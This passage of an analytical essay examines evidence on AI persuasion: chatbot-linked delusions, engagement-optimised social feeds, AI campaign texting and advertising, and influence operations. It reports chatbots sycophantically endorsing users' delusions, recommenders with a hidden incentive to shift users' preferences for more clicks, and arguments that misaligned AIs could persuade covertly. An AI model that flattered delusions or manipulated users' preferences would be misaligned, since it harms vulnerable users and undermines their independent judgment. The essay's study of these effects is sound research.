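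Researchers searching medical records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee found 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to using a chatbot, among 215,712 who had received mental health care since December 2022, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Aarhus University's *New research* reports that another group searched Danish records and found 38 psychiatric patients who appeared to have suffered harm from chatbots, most often delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. PsyPost puts the number of patients in those records at nearly 54,000.

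| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
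| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations in which such distortion appeared to have happened | 0.048% |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients with apparent harm from chatbots | 0.07% |
| Psychiatric News | Mental health patients with psychosis linked to chatbots | 0.013% |

The percentages are not comparable because some are shares of users, some of conversations and some of patients. A small share of users can still be many people. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates that 0.07% of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week was about 560,000.

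OpenAI's figures could be far too high or too low, because small errors can greatly distort estimates of a rare condition. Suppose 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software finds them all but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. It would report a rate of 0.07%, and about 70% of those flagged would be false alarms. The records could understate the problem, because a patient counts only if staff asked about chatbots or the patient mentioned one, and someone wrote it down.

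Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports from users and their families that a support group had collected through its website. They judged that 102 of these described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Isolation appeared in 57% of all reports, compulsive use of the chatbot in 13%, and suicide in four reports.

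About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness. This is probably an underestimate, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about it. Of the people reporting on themselves, 55% mentioned one.

Some people had no known history of mental illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT repeatedly supported these beliefs. He needed hospital treatment, but seven months after leaving he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

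### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

A person who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and develop grand plans, all of which could lead to heavy use of a chatbot. The illness could therefore cause the chatbot use, or each could make the other worse. Delusions also tend to involve topics in the news. Besides the 28 cases linked to chatbot use, the Vanderbilt researchers found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it.

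In most of the Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot seemed to worsen existing symptoms, and it rarely triggered them. But 61% of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis, which suggests that people may be most susceptible while an illness is developing. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks such people are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

In Morrin and colleagues' data, harm most often began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to remember earlier conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Either change could have made the chatbot more harmful to vulnerable people, but the timing is not clear evidence of this. Chatbot use was growing and the press had begun to report on "AI psychosis", so more people may have connected their problems with AI.

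John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, told Harvard's news site (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients after reading the reports, but it never came. This is evidence against a large general increase in psychosis, though it does not rule out a few hundred severe cases spread across many countries.

Alternatively, harm may depend more on the conversation than on the person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence. Even this user can become confident in something false when talking to a chatbot biased towards agreeing. If real people behave similarly, a long enough conversation with a sycophantic chatbot could harm people with no particular weakness. The harm would still be concentrated, but among the heaviest users.

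To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow a large group of people from before they start using chatbots heavily. A company could also give a less sycophantic model to randomly chosen users first, then compare how often they and users of the old model show signs of delusion. This could be ethical if the company expected the new model to be safer.

### Why surveys can miss rare, severe effects

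The evidence that effects are spread evenly is compatible with the evidence that they are concentrated, because the two concern different people and different outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants chose to take paid surveys and had to pass an attention check, so they are unlikely to include someone in the middle of a psychotic episode. Their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas the people in Morrin and colleagues' reports had typically used a chatbot for a year, among the reports that gave a figure.

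Even a representative survey could fail to detect the most susceptible people. If they make up 0.07% of the population, a sample of 6,923 people, the size Hackenburg and colleagues used, would contain about five of them. If each of the five moved 50 points more than everyone else, they would raise the average effect by only 0.035 points. The experiments can't detect a change that small, and standard breakdowns by age, party or education wouldn't separate those five people from the rest.

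Delusions also develop differently from political attitudes. News and conversations tend to counteract shifts in political opinion, but a delusion can grow in isolation, with a chatbot as the main source of agreement. In the cases above, the chatbot mostly strengthened ideas the user already had, so nobody needed to choose a belief and persuade the user of it. The cases are therefore evidence that some people are vulnerable to AI's influence, but weak evidence that AI could lead those people to any belief a persuader chose.

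### Using personal data to find susceptible people

If a few people are much more susceptible than others, personal data could be far more useful for choosing whom to approach than for choosing what to say. Suppose 700 people in a million are highly susceptible to a certain fraud. A program that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would list 10,623 people, of whom 630, or about 6%, would be highly susceptible. A random list of the same length would include about seven, so the program would make each message about 85 times as likely to reach a highly susceptible person. By comparison, tailoring added about 5% to persuasive effects in the British experiments.

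This calculation assumes an accuracy that nobody has shown in practice. The program would also have to predict how people respond to a message, and signs of distress or loneliness may be a poor guide to that (see the sixth section). The potential gain is much smaller for ordinary political arguments, because groups respond to them so similarly.

Users already tell chatbots a lot about their troubles, so a chatbot may not need a separate program or a purchased profile to identify susceptible people. During its normal training, Williams and colleagues' model learned to act on such clues from users.

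Finding susceptible people would not let an AI persuade everyone. A fraudster can profit from any victim, but someone who needs to change the mind of a particular judge or minister can't choose an easier target. Personal data helps them only if it shows what to say to that person, or at what times that person is unusually easy to influence.

Companies can also use the same clues to protect people. OpenAI says it moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, and that it has trained ChatGPT to avoid endorsing delusions and to encourage contact with other people. But such training may not be enough. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current chatbots conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional episodes, and the chatbots still produced the kinds of replies associated with such episodes.

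## What do engagement-optimised feeds show about influence on individuals?

Social media feeds are the closest large-scale precedent for an AI that studies people for years and keeps adjusting what it shows them. Billions of people use them, and their recommender systems use far more personal data than any persuasion experiment has had. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years and skips half the videos, leaving a record of more than half a million reactions. Researchers who gave language models personal data to help them change people's opinions typically supplied no more than about a dozen facts about each person.

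### How a feed chooses what to show

The large platforms' systems work in broadly similar ways. The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed follows these steps:

1. **Collect candidates.** The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches everyone else's posts for ones that resemble what the user has responded to before.
2. **Filter.** It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
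3. **Predict.** A model reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares, and estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it or blocking its author.
4. **Score.** The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and shares have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones.
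5. **Rank.** It lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise fill the feed, then shows the posts with the highest scores.
6. **Learn.** Whatever the user does next becomes part of the history behind later predictions.

The table shows the scoring step for three posts. The probabilities and weights are invented. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50.

| Post | Like | Reply | Block | Score |
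|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 8% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.13 |
| A recipe | 5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.06 |
| A politician the user can't stand | 0.5% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.21 |

The politician's post ranks first, although it is the one the user is least likely to like. If engineers cut the weight on replies from 10 to 4, it drops to last place.

None of the 15 actions is a change of belief. Platforms optimise for engagement because they can observe it immediately for every post, but have no good way to trace a long-term result to a single post. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that companies also have a commercial reason, because they sell their users' attention to advertisers. The choice of target affects what a feed promotes. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and switched to expected viewing time after misleading thumbnails had spread across the site.

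Even with so much data, users respond to fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and to slightly more than 5% on TikTok. The first Knight essay concludes that individuals are hard to predict and that feeds are powerful mainly in the aggregate, because they are good at finding posts that many people will like and the right audience for unusual ones. The low response rate suggests that half a million observations of a person give little control over what that person does next. It doesn't prove that the predictions are poor, since a system might correctly predict that a user won't click on anything available.

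### Could a feed learn to change its users?

A recommender can get more clicks by finding posts that suit its users better, or by changing the users so that they click more. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. The designers want better predictions, but the system would score equally well if it made people more predictable. The paper calls this incentive "hidden" while the system doesn't act on it. A change to the learning algorithm or the training set-up can cause the system to start acting on it, even if the official goal stays the same.

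Whether a feed changes a user's preferences could depend partly on how far ahead the system optimises. In an invented example, a user clicks on 10% of cookery videos. They click on 6% of conspiracy videos at first, but on 20% once the feed has shown them 200. A system that always maximises the next click will choose cookery every time and get 100 clicks from 1,000 videos. A system that maximises total clicks will choose conspiracy videos and get 172 (12 from the first 200 and 160 from the other 800). It can do this using only data on how clicks change over time, without any concept of manipulation.

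*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that systems trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. It proposes estimating these shifts before release, using a model of users trained on past behaviour, and penalising shifts that go beyond what would have happened without interference. The method worked in simulations. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that most such research treats manipulation as an accident, although a company or individual could pursue it for money or political gain.

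Evidence from real platforms is much weaker. X's published score adds up immediate reactions to a single post, so the ranking model gets no direct reward for what the user will want next month. The incentive could still have some effect, because one of the 15 actions in the score is following the author, which changes what the user sees from then on. Companies also tune their feeds for longer sessions and more return visits, so they might keep a ranking rule that happens to change users because it does well in tests.

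Feeds can also become more extreme without any system planning to change users. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which rankings that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement led people to consume more ideologically extreme material. This result concerns what people choose to read, which can change without their beliefs changing.

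### Switching the ranking off

The largest experiments on feeds and political attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in a collaboration between Meta and independent academics. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers moved a sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first.

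The change led people to spend substantially less time on both platforms and to be less active on them. They saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. After three months, however, the researchers found no significant difference in political attitudes or in affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Companion experiments that limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements also found no effect on attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, thought these results showed the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing feeds.

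Critics later pointed out that during the study, around the election, Meta introduced emergency measures that reduced misinformation in its ordinary ranked feed. The researchers may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less misinformation than usual. If so, the finding that ranking reduced untrustworthy content might not hold at other times, and the lack of an effect on attitudes is weaker evidence about the normal feed.

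The participants had also used ranked feeds before the study began. If ranking had already changed their opinions, three months without it might not be enough to change them back. An experiment that only switches ranking off can't distinguish a lasting effect of ranking from no effect.

### Switching the ranking on

X allowed a better test because its users could choose either type of feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning ranking on as well as off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations. For political opinions, a positive number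 means a shift in a conservative direction or, on Ukraine, a pro-Kremlin one.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Rejecting the investigations into Donald Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

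Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one changed their opinions on all three subjects by a statistically significant amount, but switching users from ranked to chronological changed none of them. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The likely explanation is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that a chronological feed would have shown these users 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched. People who later turn the ranking off still follow those accounts, which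 may explain why the Meta experiment found no effect.

The two groups of users differed because people had originally chosen their own feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but people who choose a chronological feed might react differently to ranking for reasons nobody measured. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages.

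An effect of 0.12 standard deviations equals 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. In the contest with experts, a single conversation with AI moved opinions by about 13 points, but the AI was trying to persuade people, which apparently wasn't the purpose of X's feed. The feed experiment also compared two ways of ordering posts on the same platform, so it doesn't measure any influence the two feeds had in common.

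A shorter experiment fits the general pattern. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) had users spend a week on each type of Twitter feed. The news they saw changed greatly, but their attitudes to the platform and its information stayed mostly stable.

### Ranking posts to change attitudes

Some researchers have ranked feeds to try to change how people feel about their political opponents. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence, and the extension acted on posts that contained at least four of them.

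The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with the feeds altered for the last seven. When the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, people's warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). When it added more hostile posts, warmth fell by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8). People also felt less angry and sad while reading the less hostile feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Neither change had a significant effect on how much people used X.

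Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. For example, one ranking promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

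Six months of treatment therefore had no larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues had found after a week. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, partly because their extension worked only on desktop computers and partly because writers would then have a reason to produce different posts.

Experiments on individual users can't capture that last effect. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn to post the kinds of messages that ranking rewards, which changes what everyone sees, including people in a control group. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a change to chronological feeds and found that debate became consistently less divided, but the effect was visible only in the network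 as a whole. A feed could therefore influence a society considerably even if its direct effect on each reader is small, and this kind of influence doesn't depend on detailed knowledge of any individual.

### What people click and what they want

Several audits have compared what feeds promote with what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about each of the first ten tweets they would have seen in the ranked feed and the first ten in the chronological feed.

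Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users liked the tweets in the ranked feed only slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because fewer tweets came from the other side.

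A later study of 715 X users compared their feeds with their answers to a questionnaire on 19 basic values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the ranked feed was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Replies seem to be the main reason. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) explains that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they objected to, and the system seemed to learn more from replies than from likes. X's former head of product responded that the company knew about the problem and had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. He said this had cut such provocative content by an order of magnitude.

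Other studies have similar findings. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, and the resulting order didn't correlate with X's ranking. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable posts. The study excluded people without this gap, so it helps explain the gap but can't show how common it is. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, though the heaviest users prefer ranked ones by 44% to 38%.

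These audits show that a system can get people to do things they don't endorse, such as spending an evening arguing with strangers. This counts as persuasion if persuasion includes changing what people do. But the feed does this by finding posts that provoke people as they already are. Someone who replies furiously to a politician, for example, has not come to agree with the politician.

### Strong control of attention, weak control of opinion?

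One reassuring reading of this record is that detailed personal data and constant optimisation are not enough to control what people think. Some of the world's richest companies have spent more than a decade optimising feeds with enormous amounts of such data. They learned to hold people's attention, but the feeds' effects on opinion are so small that researchers need thousands of participants to detect them.

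In the X experiment, switching ranking on moved opinions nearly as much as it raised engagement (0.12 versus 0.14 standard deviations). Feeds may be worth billions without strongly controlling any one person, because a small gain in attention is valuable across billions of people.

On the other reading, feeds have had little effect on opinion because nobody was trying to change it. X's system predicts 15 user actions and learns from all of them, but it gets no data on what users think about Ukraine. The shift in opinion about Ukraine was apparently a by-product of ranking for engagement. A system designed to change opinions might change them much more, just as YouTube's recommendations changed when the company started optimising for viewing time instead of clicks.

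The rankings designed to reduce hostility provide a partial test of this second reading, because they targeted an attitude and their effects were still small. However, their designers based the rules on theory and did not adjust them according to whose feelings changed. Nobody has published an experiment in which a large platform continually measured opinions and trained its feed to change them.

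Such a platform would have plenty of data. If it had a billion users and asked one in 1,000 of them a question each day, it would collect a million daily answers, about 18 times the number of conversations used to train the persuasion reward model. It would be harder to work out which posts had changed people's answers. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so a change over one week could be due to any of about 1,100 posts, or to something that happened offline. The platform could avoid this problem by comparing whole ranking rules, as Stray and colleagues did, but would learn much less about what influences each person.

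The second reading is more convincing about what is possible, because a system's results on a goal it wasn't optimised for are poor evidence of how well it could do if it were. The first reading still counts against one version of the forecast, in which knowing enough about people automatically gives control over their opinions. Feeds had the data about people but no signal about their opinions, and they changed those opinions only modestly.

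### How a chatbot differs

A feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, like the campaigns that picked from a few finished advertisements, while a chatbot can write its own messages. A feed also mixes posts from many people, so one in favour of nuclear power may appear just above one against it, whereas a chatbot can argue for the same position throughout a conversation.

Feeds and chatbots also get different feedback. A user who scrolls past a post gives no reason, and furious and friendly replies both count as engagement. Someone talking to a chatbot may explain what they found unconvincing, and researchers can trace a change of opinion to a few pages of text rather than a week of posts.

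Feeds have some advantages over chatbots. They reach people who never asked to discuss politics, and each item can look like the independent view of a friend or stranger, whereas everything a chatbot writes comes from one source. A feed can also lead people to follow accounts that keep showing them similar messages after the engagement-based ranking stops. An assistant with a long memory might have a similarly lasting effect if people came to rely on it for news.

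A commercial chatbot may be optimised more like a feed than like the AI in a persuasion experiment. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings or return visits is optimising for approval or engagement, and any effect on opinion would again be a by-product. That effect can still be harmful, as it was in the simulation of a therapy chatbot trained on user approval. But to turn its chatbot into a persuader, the company would have to choose a position and reward the model for moving people towards it.

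## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary life?

People who take part in persuasion experiments have agreed, usually for pay, to read whatever the AI writes. In ordinary life, a persuader first has to find people and get them to listen. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is the difficult one. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, expects this difficulty to limit good uses of AI persuasion as well as bad ones.

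Linch sees little AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. He also suspects that people who volunteer for such studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true of many policy questions, but it fits less well with the experiment in which believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds.

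### How many votes could a chatbot win?

The number of people a persuader wins over is roughly a product of five factors:

people reached × share who engage × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts × share that rivals don't cancel

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts tried to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, by using an AI assistant to text voters the group had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%.

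Nobody has published the other three factors for this campaign, so the example relies on assumptions:

- Of every 100 people who reply, 5 switch to Taylor. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, preferences moved by up to about 10 points among people who favoured the other candidate, but the effects were smaller in the United States than in Canada and Poland, so 5 may be too high for an American election.
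- A third of this effect lasts until people vote, about the share that was left more than a month after those experiments.
- Rival persuaders win back half of those who remain. This is a guess.

The campaign would then gain 10,000 × 5% × 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 83 votes. The table shows what happens if one factor at a time rises to its maximum.

| Change to the example | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
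| Rivals win back nobody | 167 |
| The whole effect lasts | 250 |
| Everyone who replies switches to Taylor | 1,667 |
| Everyone who gets a text replies | 9,167 |

Doubling any factor doubles the number of votes gained, but the share of people who engage has by far the most room to rise. If AI is one and a half times as persuasive as an elite debater, using it instead of the debater would raise the gain from about 55 votes to 83. Tailoring that made each conversation 5% more persuasive would add 4 votes to that. Raising the reply rate from 0.9% to 10% would add more than 800, although the extra people might be less interested and harder to persuade.

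The example probably overstates the campaign's gain, because it assumes that everyone who replied had a full conversation. If only 15% of them did, and the others were not persuaded, the gain would be about 12 votes.

### Who answers a campaign's texts?

Other campaigns report similarly low engagement. Tadepalli cites one, described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded to an AI chatbot. Of those who responded, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

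A partner at Vector Political, a firm that runs AI texting, gave higher figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* He said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. That is well below the response rate he gave, but the figures are consistent if he counted only the longer exchanges as conversations. If each text went to a different person, his percentages imply 12,500 to 50,000 of these longer exchanges.

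These rates are weak evidence of how well AI argues. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone replies. A voter who ignores the text has therefore usually read nothing the AI wrote. Many Americans are also tired of political texts. One woman in Cleveland described getting up to five a day, and Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

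A campaign could measure persuasion by randomly dividing the people who reply into two groups. The AI would argue for the candidate with one group and only answer practical questions about voting with the other. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference in support would be about 1 percentage point, so a later survey could detect a 5-point effect if most of them answered it. These campaigns have released counts of replies but no data on how anyone voted.

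### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) summarises an article from the journalism organisation Poynter. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections. Tadepalli links the total to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Of the advertisements, 90% came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who did badly in the midterms.

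The advertisements used a different technology from the chatbots in the experiments. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes one in which a lifelike imitation of the Democratic candidate Sherrod Brown outstays his welcome at a birthday party. AI produced the footage, but viewers could not ask it questions or raise objections. The Wesleyan Media Project counts any advertisement "generated or enhanced" with AI tools, so its totals can include ones that people wrote. Such advertisements are evidence of whether AI can produce effective campaign videos, but they are little evidence of its skill in conversation.

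AI advertisements were also a small part of the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending on all advertising for the elections at more than $7 billion by late October, so the $187 million spent on AI advertisements was less than 3% of the total. Even if each dollar spent on them had achieved twice as much as a dollar spent on other advertisements, the total effect of advertising would have risen by less than 3%.

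Tadepalli reports that campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertising. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026), a trade-press report, describes research in which consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by humans, but people can dislike an advertisement that changes their minds.

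### Can election results show whether AI persuaded anyone?

Tadepalli's main argument from the results compares them with opinion polls. He reasons that if AI messages had changed minds, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans, who did most of the AI advertising, and polls would have partly missed it. Instead, polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

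Comparing the result with polls is better than looking only at who won, because polls give some idea of what would have happened otherwise. But the comparison can detect only persuasion that took place after the poll. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) came out on 4 September, when campaigns had spent at least 43% of the eventual $187 million. Polls in October would already have included any effect of that money. Polls can also be wrong about who will vote or which voters answer surveys, and an error of four points could easily hide an AI effect of half a point in either direction.

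Taylor won easily in Wisconsin after a chatbot had campaigned for her, which by the same reasoning would count in AI's favour. But only about 10,000 people replied to the chatbot, too few to conclude that it won her the election. James Talarico's win in the Texas Senate race doesn't prove much either. He was one of the candidates most often imitated in deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings), and he might have won by more without them.

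The midterms are evidence against the idea that anyone with access to AI can already swing elections by large margins. But they are weak evidence about what AI conversations could do if campaigns used them widely, because few did. In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), a March survey of American political consultants, most respondents still used AI mainly for internal tasks.

### Influence operations that found no audience

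Campaigns have to worry about their reputation, but covert operations run by foreign governments can lie and pretend to be ordinary citizens. Tadepalli points out that these operations have not done well either. OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024, described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

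Producing text cheaply therefore did not get the operations OpenAI reported an audience. Posts by unknown accounts have to compete with everything else in a feed, and additional posts may just compete with one another. However, these operations used models from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI could report only the operations it had found. An operation whose accounts passed for real people would be more likely to succeed and less likely to appear in the report.

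Tadepalli also sees many bot accounts on X and no sign that they persuade anyone, but he can judge only the bots he recognises. The University of Zurich's covert test shows that AI comments can persuade people on a real forum, but its users had asked to have their minds changed, so the AI did not have to get their attention.

### The price of a persuaded voter

A chatbot costs almost nothing to run compared with a canvasser, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people, which makes the overall savings much smaller. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes this expense and puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $10 million could persuade about 133,000 to 208,000 people using AI, instead of 100,000.

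A rough calculation shows why reaching people matters more than arguing well. Suppose a text costs 3 cents. At the Wisconsin reply rate, a campaign must send 110 texts to get one reply, at a cost of $3.30. If 5% of those who reply change their minds, each persuaded voter costs $66. Making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would reduce this to $44, while raising the reply rate to 10% instead would reduce it to $6.

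### From attitudes to actions

Most experiments measure changes in people's attitudes, but a campaign needs people to vote, donate or turn up. AI can influence actions too, and has raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. But in experiments with real petitions, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on political action. A conversation that moves someone's opinion by 13 points may therefore be no more likely to produce a signature than one that moves it by 5.

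Attitude experiments can also understate AI's influence. Some people already agree with a cause and need only a reason to act, so AI can change what they do without changing their opinion. Alter thinks campaign texts can still increase turnout, which would be an example. Forecasters therefore cannot work out AI's effect on behaviour from a survey scale. Petitions and small donations are also easy tests, because participants can act at once, while a voter has to remember and make the effort days or weeks later.

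### The attention that assistants already have

AI assistants don't have to interrupt anyone, which is the most important reply to the sceptics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that some ask about politics. Users start these conversations, so the share who engage, in the formula above, is close to 100%.

Suppose that 300 million people use chatbots in a week and one in 1,000 of them asks about politics. That would be 300,000 people, 30 times the number who replied to the Wisconsin assistant. If the chatbots took a side and persuaded 5% of them, 15,000 people would change their minds in a week, before accounting for fading effects or opposing messages. At the same rate, the Wisconsin assistant would have persuaded 500 people over the whole campaign.

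Some users ask for a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor and asked Claude how to vote. It advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate. She had not made up her mind and wanted advice, so Claude did not have to overcome any resistance.

People trust AI less than such stories suggest. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a survey in which 14% of people considered AI more accurate about candidates than the candidates' own information, 36% considered it less accurate, and 14% considered the two equally accurate. Under-35s were hardly more trusting, with 31% rating AI at least as accurate, compared with 28% of all respondents. Trust may grow if people find assistants reliable on everyday matters, as Barnes expected, but a few bad answers could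 reduce it.

Rivals may also have fewer chances to respond. A television viewer is likely to see both sides' advertisements, but a company could make its assistant favour one side in millions of private conversations, and the other side wouldn't know what to answer. Outsiders can also influence what assistants tell people, so a campaign can reach voters through an assistant without contacting them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research in which chatbots kept citing Senator Jon Ossoff's website, apparently because its pages were detailed and clearly labelled.

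The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI could also influence a person's allies, constituents and social media, so even someone who avoided AI would be affected. Such covert influence would be hard to detect in public opinion, though that is not evidence that it is happening. If assistants moved voters by 1 point over a year, the change would look much like the ordinary shifts caused by news and the economy. Researchers could more easily detect bias in the assistants themselves, by regularly asking each one the same questions from many accounts and looking for changes in the answers.

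### Personal data for winning attention

If the main obstacle to persuasion is getting people's attention, personal data might help a persuader more with that than with improving the argument. A persuader could use the data to choose an opening that someone will want to answer, or to time the message, for example just after the person receives a large medical bill and may be thinking about health policy for the first time.

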